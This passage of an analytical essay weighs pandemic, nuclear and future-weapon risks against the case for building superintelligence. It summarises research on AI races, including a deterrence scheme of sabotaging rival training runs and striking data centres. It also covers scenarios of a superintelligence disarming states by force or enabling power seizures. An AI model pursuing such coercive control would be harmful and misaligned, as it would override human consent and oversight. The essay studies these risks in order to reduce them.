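The United States has cut some pandemic defences and funded or proposed others. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The CDC's wastewater monitoring system, which had relied on temporary COVID-19 money, nearly lost its funding before Congress acted in February 2026, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026). The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reports that supporters were campaigning again by June because nothing guaranteed money beyond the autumn. In its 2027 budget request, the CDC asked for money for a "Biothreat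 Radar" that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry.

In a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology, scientific and public health organisations asked for at least $120 million for the wastewater system in 2027, or about 35 cents per American. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* cites a RAND estimate that the system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. Even if such pandemics came once a century and the estimate were ten times too high, the benefit would average about $1.50 per person a year.

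WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing adequately for pandemics worldwide would cost about $31 billion a year. The International Monetary Fund put the economic loss from COVID-19 through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, enough to pay for more than 400 years of preparation.

### Missing knowledge and missing deployment

Most of the weaknesses in these defences come from not using existing knowledge. Suppliers know how to screen DNA orders, factories can make reusable respirators, and filters have worked for decades. Faster wastewater results mostly require couriers, laboratory automation and steady funding. Governments could fix these weaknesses within a few years, which is much shorter than the delays to superintelligence that people debate.

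Other gaps require research. Nobody knows how to make a vaccine quickly against every kind of virus, or how reliably sequencing would detect a silent infection that leaves little trace in sewage. It is also unclear how much far-UVC would reduce infections across a whole city, although larger trials could answer that without a major scientific advance.

Vaccines against unfamiliar or resistant pathogens are the strongest case for needing much better science. Even against these pathogens, respirators and clean air could protect people while scientists worked on a vaccine, if somebody had bought the equipment before the outbreak. It is still hard to judge how well these defences would work together against an attacker who had studied them, because exercises and natural outbreaks can only partly test that.

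## Nuclear war and weapons not yet invented

Nine states already have nuclear weapons, and some of them could launch within minutes, on purpose or by mistake. A nuclear war is far more likely than human extinction from one, so the two need separate estimates.

### How likely a nuclear war is

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

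Historians have found many more such incidents in Cold War archives, but scholars still dispute how close the world came to war and how much luck it needed, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The absence of a nuclear war does little to settle this. Suppose there have been ten serious close calls since 1945. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had a 90% chance of avoiding one, and the average risk was about 0.12% a year. If each had a 10% chance, the world still had a 35% chance of avoiding one, and the average risk was about 1.2% a year.

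Expert forecasts span a similar range, partly because the surveys covered different events. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) compares several earlier surveys with its own, the largest so far. The table gives median forecasts.

| Year and respondents | Event | Forecast | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
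| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022, Persuasion Tournament experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, Persuasion Tournament superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | 10 million killed before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
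| 2024, 41 superforecasters | 10 million killed before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The attack that the 2005 panel thought 20% likely did not happen, which was the outcome the panel considered more likely. The superforecasters' two estimates are hard to reconcile. Both work out to 0.05% a year, but a war that kills 10 million people should be more likely than one that kills 800 million. This may be because different people gave the two estimates in different years.

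The 2024 survey is more careful than most. The typical participant spent nine hours on it and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin. The experts' estimates imply about a 7% chance of a war that kills 10 million people over thirty years, compared with 1.5% for the superforecasters' estimates.

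### Whether it would end humanity

The Persuasion Tournament's forecasts imply that roughly one catastrophic nuclear war in 15 would end humanity in the experts' view, and one in 54 in the superforecasters' view. These ratios come from dividing each group's forecast of extinction from nuclear weapons by its forecast of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the extinction risk is about 1 in 14,000 a year for the experts and 1 in 105,000 for the superforecasters. Ord's estimate for the century, which also covers a collapse without recovery, comes to 1 in 100,000 a year.

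Blast, fire and radiation would kill enormous numbers of people, but mostly in and downwind of the countries under attack. A small regional nuclear exchange would not be an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom wrote in 2002. The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction therefore depends mainly on nuclear winter. For a nuclear winter to occur, burning cities would have to produce a lot of soot, in fires strong enough to carry it into the stratosphere. Sunlight would then warm the soot, making it rise higher, and it could stay up for years.

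In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University modelled how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and more than 5 billion people die, mostly of hunger. In their scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, the soot ranges from 5 million to 47 million tonnes, with about 250 million deaths at the low end and more than 2 billion at the high end.

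The main dispute is about the fires. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred bombs, each roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they found no nuclear winter. Critics replied that the researchers had modelled an area with too little to burn. A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supported both sides to some extent. Its results depended heavily on how much fuel there was, and nobody knows how well modern concrete cities would burn.

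Large fires provide some evidence about how high smoke rises. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to some predictions. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as the nuclear winter models predict. But those wildfires sent up less than a hundredth of the mass in Xia's worst case.

Even if Xia's team is right, around 3 billion people would survive the worst case, and stored food and crops suited to the cold would save more. Extinction would require something else to kill the survivors, such as a second war or a disease. The superforecasters' estimate of one in 54 seems more plausible than the experts' one in 15, and may still be too high. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely the survivors would be to fail to rebuild.

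### What would make nuclear war less likely

Williams and colleagues asked about six policies. The experts thought all six together would halve the risk, and the superforecasters expected a 42% reduction. Both groups had the same two favourites. One is a secure communications network that would let the leaders of nuclear states talk during a crisis, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. The other is "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or because of a mistake.

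| | Crisis network | Failsafe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk, experts | 25% | 20% |
| Reduction in risk, superforecasters | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption, experts | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of adoption, superforecasters | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of adoption with $500 million of funding, experts | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of adoption with $500 million of funding, superforecasters | 18% | 10% |

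By the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the crisis network would lower the chance of a war by 0.1 × 25% × 5%, or about 1 in 800. If the war killed 10 million people, that would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' figures give about $420,000 a life. Both amounts are low by the standards of government safety spending in rich countries. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, participants gave relatively little weight to some better-known proposals, including promises never to use nuclear weapons first and ending the US president's sole authority to launch them.

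So people already know of measures that would probably help but expect governments not to adopt them. Bostrom makes a similar point about the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced it and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, because neither trusted the other and nobody could enforce a bargain.

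Some of the obstacles are technical. For example, it is hard to prove that a warhead is real without revealing its design, and a better way to inspect warheads would make treaties easier to sign. A superintelligence might find one, or think of a compromise that diplomats had missed, but it could not make governments want the same things. A superintelligence could also remove the danger by force. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that one could probably develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. Rival governments would fear this, because whoever controlled the superintelligence would no longer have to persuade them.

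### Which technology comes first

The case for superintelligence is stronger for dangers that do not exist yet. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unknown weapon or negotiate a treaty on it, but a superintelligence could work on new dangers as they appeared. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives more weight to human-made risks than to natural ones. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and would be better at recognising when a new technology needed precautions.

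This is why Bostrom cares about the order in which technologies arrive. In his 2003 example, a superintelligence could protect humanity from advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and could make weapons, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive every danger in turn.

Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from nanotechnology is 5% (both numbers are invented). If superintelligence comes first and then prevents any nanotechnology disaster, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If ten such technologies come first, each with a 5% risk, the chance falls to 54%. Even if safety work eliminated the AI risk in the meantime, the chance would be only 60%, so building superintelligence first would be clearly better.

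The conclusion changes if only one of those technologies would arrive during the delay. Waiting is then better if the extra time reduces the AI risk from 10% to below about 5.3%, because 0.95 × 0.947 is roughly 0.9. The argument therefore depends on how many dangerous technologies people would invent during the delay, which nobody can reliably forecast.

This argument also assumes that a superintelligence would protect people from dangerous inventions and not just speed up their arrival. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists nanotechnology and advanced weapons among the things a superintelligence would soon develop. If its makers let others use these, or if several rival states had superintelligences, the dangerous inventions could all arrive within a few years. Weaker AI might also bring some of them forward, so that humanity would face them before it had a superintelligence.

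### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, but people have no way to uninvent a technology once it exists.

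He illustrates the danger with an alternative history. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A government could try to keep this secret, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. It could ban glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

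Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how they govern the world. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that, by default, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everybody condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so widely that nearly any act will appeal to somebody.

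A new technology could let small groups cause mass destruction, as an easily engineered pathogen would. Another could make it safe for a state to strike first. Submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because neither side could find and destroy the other's fleet, so an attacker could expect retaliation. An invention that exposed submarines might remove this deterrent. However, the typical expert in the 2024 survey did not raise the estimated risk if submarines became easier to detect. A third technology could let millions of people profit from activities that each do a little damage, as with climate change but much worse. Finally, an experiment could unexpectedly destroy the world.

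Making people less violent would do little to reduce the risk if mass destruction were easy to cause. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or some 8,000 people worldwide, would carry out such an attack whatever the penalty. He estimates that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one attacker or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across five factors of ten, halving the number of attackers shifts it by about 0.3 of one factor, which is 6% of the range.

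States would instead have to catch attackers before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. States that refused to take part would shelter attackers, so some authority would also have to be able to compel them.

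A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom's claim concerns only a discovery so dangerous that a single misuse could kill billions, though critics often take it as a call for mass surveillance now. But Bostrom does doubt that people could wait until such a discovery to prepare. A surveillance system would take years to build and a treaty perhaps decades, while a dangerous method could spread online within days. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off.

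### Speculation, tyranny and delay

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. That seems fair, but it doesn't tell us how likely a catastrophe is in any given year. A "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might be an excellent reason to accept extra AI risk in the next thirty years if people would invent it in ten years, but it is no reason if they would not invent it for three centuries.

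Total surveillance and world government could also be as bad as the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If that lasted forever, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving the job to a superintelligence doesn't remove this danger, because its makers might design it to serve only themselves. Superintelligence also isn't obviously necessary for the Panopticon, which requires cheap cameras, fairly good image recognition, a great many officers, and the missing element, people's consent, which they have good reasons to withhold.

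A less drastic option is to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He would have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He rejects stopping technology altogether, since permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

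Bostrom objects that slowing a technology only delays the danger and cannot solve the problem if attack always remains easier than defence. That is a reason to want a superintelligence eventually, but not to hurry to build one while safety work is still reducing the risk from AI. Slowing a technology also works only if people can recognise a dangerous line of research beforehand and enough governments agree to restrain it.

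Superintelligence could also be a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance that a bomb would destroy the world, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The American scientists would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

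### A race that could start a war

Fear of a rival's superintelligence could also lead to war before anybody has built one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole possession of a superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. It might find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build defences that made retaliation impossible. Its rivals would have reason to act while they still could. Preventive action has been considered before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

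Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual threats of sabotage to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and turn to open cyberattacks if that failed. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and a wider war. Moving the data centres underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so any project would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think the likely result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence. If so, a state that rushed to build a superintelligence would not get the early protection it wanted.

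The main weakness of deterrence is the difficulty of knowing when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might still attack too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow AI without stopping it permanently.

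*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking pays only if the value of winning exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, the threshold is 910 if the strike has a 10% chance of success (π) and about 12 if it has a 90% chance. Secure submarines keep π low and the threshold high. In the model's AI race there is no retaliation, because the first state to build an obedient superintelligence dominates completely. Holding back doesn't make the world safer either, since the rival will run the same risk of catastrophe anyway. This conclusion assumes that the loser can do nothing. Sabotage before the race ends would supply some of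 the missing deterrent, but it would also bring the instability described above.

There are reasons to doubt that a war would follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacks might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over research that looks harmless.

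The first of these reasons weakens as leaders start to take superintelligence seriously. The newsletter *Import AI 430* quotes a RAND study which found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive, lasting military advantages for the first mover. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive American response. More convincing arguments that a superintelligence could disarm every other power give those powers more reason to stop it from being built.

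Governments could reduce the danger in several ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the leading state show its rivals that it would not dominate them even if it could. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever a rival's AI might do, whoever is ahead. Slowing AI development together would remove much of the motive for an attack, but enforcement could itself involve military force. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort, against a state that builds a superintelligence anyway.

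None of these works estimates how much a race would raise the chance of nuclear war, but even a small increase could cancel the benefit of having a superintelligence sooner. At the 2024 experts' rate of 0.25% a year, a superintelligence that arrived ten years sooner and immediately ended the nuclear danger would avoid a risk of at most about 2.5%. A race that doubled the yearly risk for ten years would add the same amount. The typical participant in that survey thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the yearly risk.

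## What a superintelligence could do that people and lesser AI could not

An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these hazards. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom mentions advice on world-scale decisions, help coordinating efforts to avoid war, and defence against new bioweapons. Other writers add constant monitoring for misuse and settlements beyond the Earth. Each kind of help speeds up or improves one step of a longer process, and the other steps still need factories, rockets, volunteers or votes. How much a superintelligence would add therefore depends on which step is limiting progress.

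### Faster research

In 2003 Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They calculate that this would take about 600 times today's research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers often duplicate each other's work. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they expect AI research effort to grow about fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, even on cautious assumptions. At that rate, it would be nearly ten million times as large after ten years.

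But research also involves building and testing things. Suppose a project takes *c* years of thinking and *p* years of physical work. If the thinking goes *s* times faster, the project takes

*c*/*s* + *p* years.

If half of a ten-year project is thinking, doing that thinking a hundred times faster would cut the project to 5.05 years, and no further speedup in thinking could cut it below five. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so an instant design would have brought the vaccine forward by only that much.

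MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and laboratory equipment would slow progress. But they argue that researchers with almost unlimited thinking available could design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some tests with simulations, which would also reduce *p*. This is fairly convincing for manufacturing but less so for vaccine trials, because regulators would have to accept a simulation instead of waiting to see which volunteers fall ill.

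A superintelligence would help most where nobody knows what to make, as with vaccines against HIV or against a pathogen designed to resist vaccines. It would help much less with asteroid defence, which mainly lacks money and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build more robots and factories, with output doubling every few years or even every few months. A superintelligence in charge of such an industry could build interceptors quickly. The same industry could build far more nuclear weapons than exist today, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would make a catastrophic nuclear winter much more likely.

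### Forecasts and advice

A superintelligence might also help people decide what to do. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be better than people at predicting the results of policies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI forecasters could earn trust on harder questions by building a record on questions whose answers people can check. Good forecasts would help officials tell real alarms from false ones when a volcano swells or an unfamiliar virus appears in sewage. However, a good record on elections and harvests is only weak evidence of skill at predicting events that have never happened.

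Governments would also have to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already take more advice from impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology.

Rapid progress would also leave less time for decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. If superintelligence made events move that quickly, people might be worse placed to decide even with its excellent advice.

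### Agreements between states

States often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, because they can't reveal secrets or can't trust each other to keep promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI might help with both problems. Two governments could each give secret information to their own AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and erase everything else. To make their promises credible, both sides could build the treaty's limits into their automated armed forces, or let a third party's AI enforce them.

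This could help with warhead inspections, but each government would first have to make sure that the delegates erase what they learn, which is another verification problem. These methods also wouldn't help much if a government preferred to keep its weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up treaty negotiations, which can take years.

They also argue that some bargains are possible only before anybody has a superintelligence. A state that doesn't know who will get there first should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one state has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. People would have to make this kind of agreement themselves, with whatever AI they have at the time.

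### Watching for misuse

Monitoring could catch attackers after they decide to attack but before they act. A superintelligence would do the work of the officers in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", and its better judgement might matter more than the savings on wages. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would carry out a mass attack, and that a monitoring system identifies all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else each year. That would produce about 800,000 false alarms, so 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. To reduce the false alarms to 8,000 a year, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than one person in a million.

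The remaining obstacle is getting people to consent to surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a system able to find bioterrorists could also find a dictator's critics. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) observes that surveillance is a large part of fire, nuclear and aviation safety, but it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He wants mathematics or physics to limit that power, so that nobody has to trust the authorities. For example, homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted, could let a DNA supplier screen an order without reading it. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build surveillance in general this way. People and lesser AI seem able to make progress on this problem, and a solution would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

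### Settlements beyond the Earth

If every defence on Earth failed, people living elsewhere could still survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think travel to other stars could become feasible soon after industry in space does. At 99% of the speed of light, a probe could reach any of the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. The first probes could carry only the machinery and information needed to start a new civilisation. This would protect humanity against extinction, but it would not protect the eight billion people on Earth.

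Mars is closer, but a settlement there would have to survive without supplies from Earth. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to build one, has estimated that this would take about a million people and at least a million tonnes of cargo. If each ship carried 100 tonnes, the cargo alone would need 10,000 flights. Ships can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, so sending a thousand at each opportunity would take nearly twenty years. Robots might reduce the number of people and amount of cargo needed.

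Even after a large asteroid impact or a nuclear winter, Earth would have breathable air and plenty of water, and would be much easier to live on than Mars. Shelters and stored food on Earth would protect people about as well as a settlement in space, for far less money. A space settlement would protect people better only against something that made the whole planet uninhabitable, and the natural events that could do this are extremely rare.

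### Whether alignment would guarantee safety

An aligned superintelligence could plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe by a large amount, but not necessarily to almost nothing. Some people think the risk would fall that far by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a danger and would be capable enough to remove all the others. But a system could outperform the best humans and still be unable to remove some dangers. In 2017 Brian Wilcox of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described a plan to cool the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through the hot rock around it, which would take thousands of years because heat moves slowly through rock. A superintelligence might think of a better plan, but there may not be one.

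Some dangers also remain because people want to keep the means of causing them. To remove these dangers completely, a superintelligence would need authority over people who had not agreed to it. Suppose a government refuses to let inspectors into its laboratories. If the superintelligence respects the refusal, some of the risk remains. If it forces its way in, it is acting as a world government, and many people would deny that humanity wanted this.

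MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that new weapons and attempts to seize power may appear while AI is still too weak to deal with them. They expect the technology explosion to significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, although it would also bring better defences.

The risk from new weapons after a launch affects whether it is better to wait or build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI risk is 10% and that a successful launch leads to ten dangerous years, each with a 0.5% risk of extinction from new weapons. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.995¹⁰, or about 86%. If those ten years follow the launch whenever it happens, launching sooner doesn't avoid them. They are part of the step risk, and people could use a delay to prepare for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures people can take now, such as installing far-UVC lamps, storing protective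 equipment and tracking new pathogens.

### Rivals and owners

Bostrom's 2003 paper mostly imagines one superintelligence, which is quite possibly unrivalled and can block any attempt to oppose it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects several unless one organisation achieves totalitarian dominance. The methods that make commercial AI obedient would also serve armies and intelligence agencies, and some of their purposes would conflict. Even if each superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted, the owners could still go to war. Nielsen uses the term "AI control fallacy" for confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it.

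A single superintelligence would avoid this conflict but give its owners enormous power, which they might use only for their own benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because it is easier to help people who already have some power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but automated forces would not refuse. The dictator would then control any more capable AI that came later.

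If "aligned" means doing what humanity would want, a machine that obeys a dictator perfectly is not aligned. Under this definition, an aligned superintelligence would be safe in that respect, but alignment is much harder to achieve because solving the technical problem is not enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to superintelligent advice to be as wide as possible, without giving people the knowledge to make bioweapons. This aim is sensible, but it depends on keeping that knowledge out of the advice.

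### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen doubts that anyone can separate beneficial knowledge from dangerous knowledge for long, because a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop semiconductors and new materials, but also nuclear weapons. An AI that searches widely for useful truths will also find dangerous ones, perhaps centuries before people would have.

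Keeping such knowledge out of a system may not work either. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its makers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performs very badly when asked to produce human viruses. But Nielsen thinks somebody could quickly undo this precaution with further training, since the model is public.

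He compares making AI safe to making matches safe. People control fire mainly through building materials, smoke alarms, inspections and fire brigades, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. Safety from new technologies would require similar changes throughout society, and a superintelligence might discover threats much faster than institutions could make those changes.

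A careful owner of a superintelligence could keep a dangerous discovery secret and work on a defence first. But the secret would last only until a rival's system made the same discovery, so the owner would have to stay well ahead or stop everyone else from building a superintelligence. Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest if several groups have superintelligences and attack is easier than defence. He thinks there are very likely cheap and simple means of mass destruction still to be discovered, but admits that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions about this. If he is right, the yearly hazard could be higher after an aligned launch than before it, which would make the removable hazard negative.

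### What lesser AI has already done

AI far short of superintelligence is already useful against several of these hazards. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which by some measures would have taken researchers millions of years of laboratory work.

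Newer programs design proteins that don't exist in nature. In January 2025 a team including Susana Vázquez Torres and David Baker of the University of Washington described small designed proteins that block snake toxins and protected mice from lethal doses. That June the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound to their targets in laboratory tests. The company tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half the targets. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 genomes, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which could kill bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. The work is promising for medicine and also supports Nielsen's point that the same understanding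 can serve good and bad purposes.

A good laboratory result may not lead to a good vaccine. The University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax have developed a vaccine meant to protect against a large group of coronaviruses, including variants that have not appeared yet. The university says the technology could prevent pandemics before they begin. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) reports that the first human trial, with 39 healthy volunteers, found the vaccine safe. Emirates 24|7's *AI-developed vaccine tested on humans shows limited results* (2026) reports that it did not significantly increase the antibody response in the roughly 30 people who received it. A small first trial mainly tests safety, and an increase is harder to detect because most adults already have coronavirus antibodies. But there is no evidence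 yet from this trial that the vaccine protects anyone. AI made the vaccine easier to design, but people still had to run a trial to find this out.

Detection has gone better. Language models at SecureBio already do most of the sorting of suspicious genetic sequences, but they can't speed up the arrival of samples.

*Amateurs Used Claude to Find a Possible Dwarf Planet* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three amateurs found an object about 590 km across beyond Neptune. They used Claude and other commercial AI models to write code that searched public images from the Rubin Observatory for slow-moving objects. They couldn't find the object in older images until AI found a bug in their work, which let them trace it through twelve years of archives. The discovery has not yet been officially recognized.

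Searches of telescope images can find asteroids that might threaten the Earth. Surveys traditionally need about four sightings in one night to identify a moving object. HelioLinc3D, a program written for the Rubin Observatory, needs fewer per night because it combines sightings from several nights, which it does with geometry and without AI. In 2023 it found a near-Earth asteroid roughly 180 m across in images from another survey, whose own software had missed it.

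Software can only search for asteroids in images that telescopes have already taken. Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World* reports that Rubin has begun its main survey and should find millions of asteroids, many of them near Earth. No program could have found that many using only the older telescopes' images.

The protein-design tools and AlphaFold are narrow AI, but the language models that sorted genetic sequences and wrote the astronomers' code are general-purpose systems. The success of these systems suggests that people don't need a superintelligence for this work, but it is weaker evidence that they don't need general AI.

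### Stopping at tools

Two proposals aim to get these benefits without building a superintelligence. Sharpe explains that Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence in AI. Developers could combine two of these properties but should avoid systems with all three. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it is highly capable in its own field but neither general nor autonomous. A very capable adviser that answered questions on any subject but never acted by itself would also be acceptable.

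Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and don't concentrate power, an idea he calls d/acc. For biology, this could mean better air filters and faster vaccines. According to Sharpe, Buterin worries that regulation is too slow and may aim at the wrong thing. For example, it might limit only the computing power used to train a system, when the computing power used to run it also matters. He prefers holding developers liable for harm or controlling hardware. His approach would still be useful if somebody built a superintelligence, whereas Aguirre's works only if almost everyone keeps to the limit.

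Developers probably would not limit themselves to AI that leaves decisions to people. Nielsen argues that autonomous systems are more satisfying to build and more profitable, at least in the short run. A company whose AI waits for a person to approve every step will lose business to one whose AI does not, and an army would face similar pressure. It also takes fairly little extra software to turn a capable adviser into a system that acts on its own advice. Sharpe admits he does not know how to ensure that enough developers choose the safer design.

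Competition between countries makes this harder. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up, and both would have less room for caution when it mattered most. He supports an international agreement instead. Another commenter replies that China might slow down too, either because it feels less pressure or because it has been copying American models. Shulman thinks this is possible but expects the gap to close anyway.

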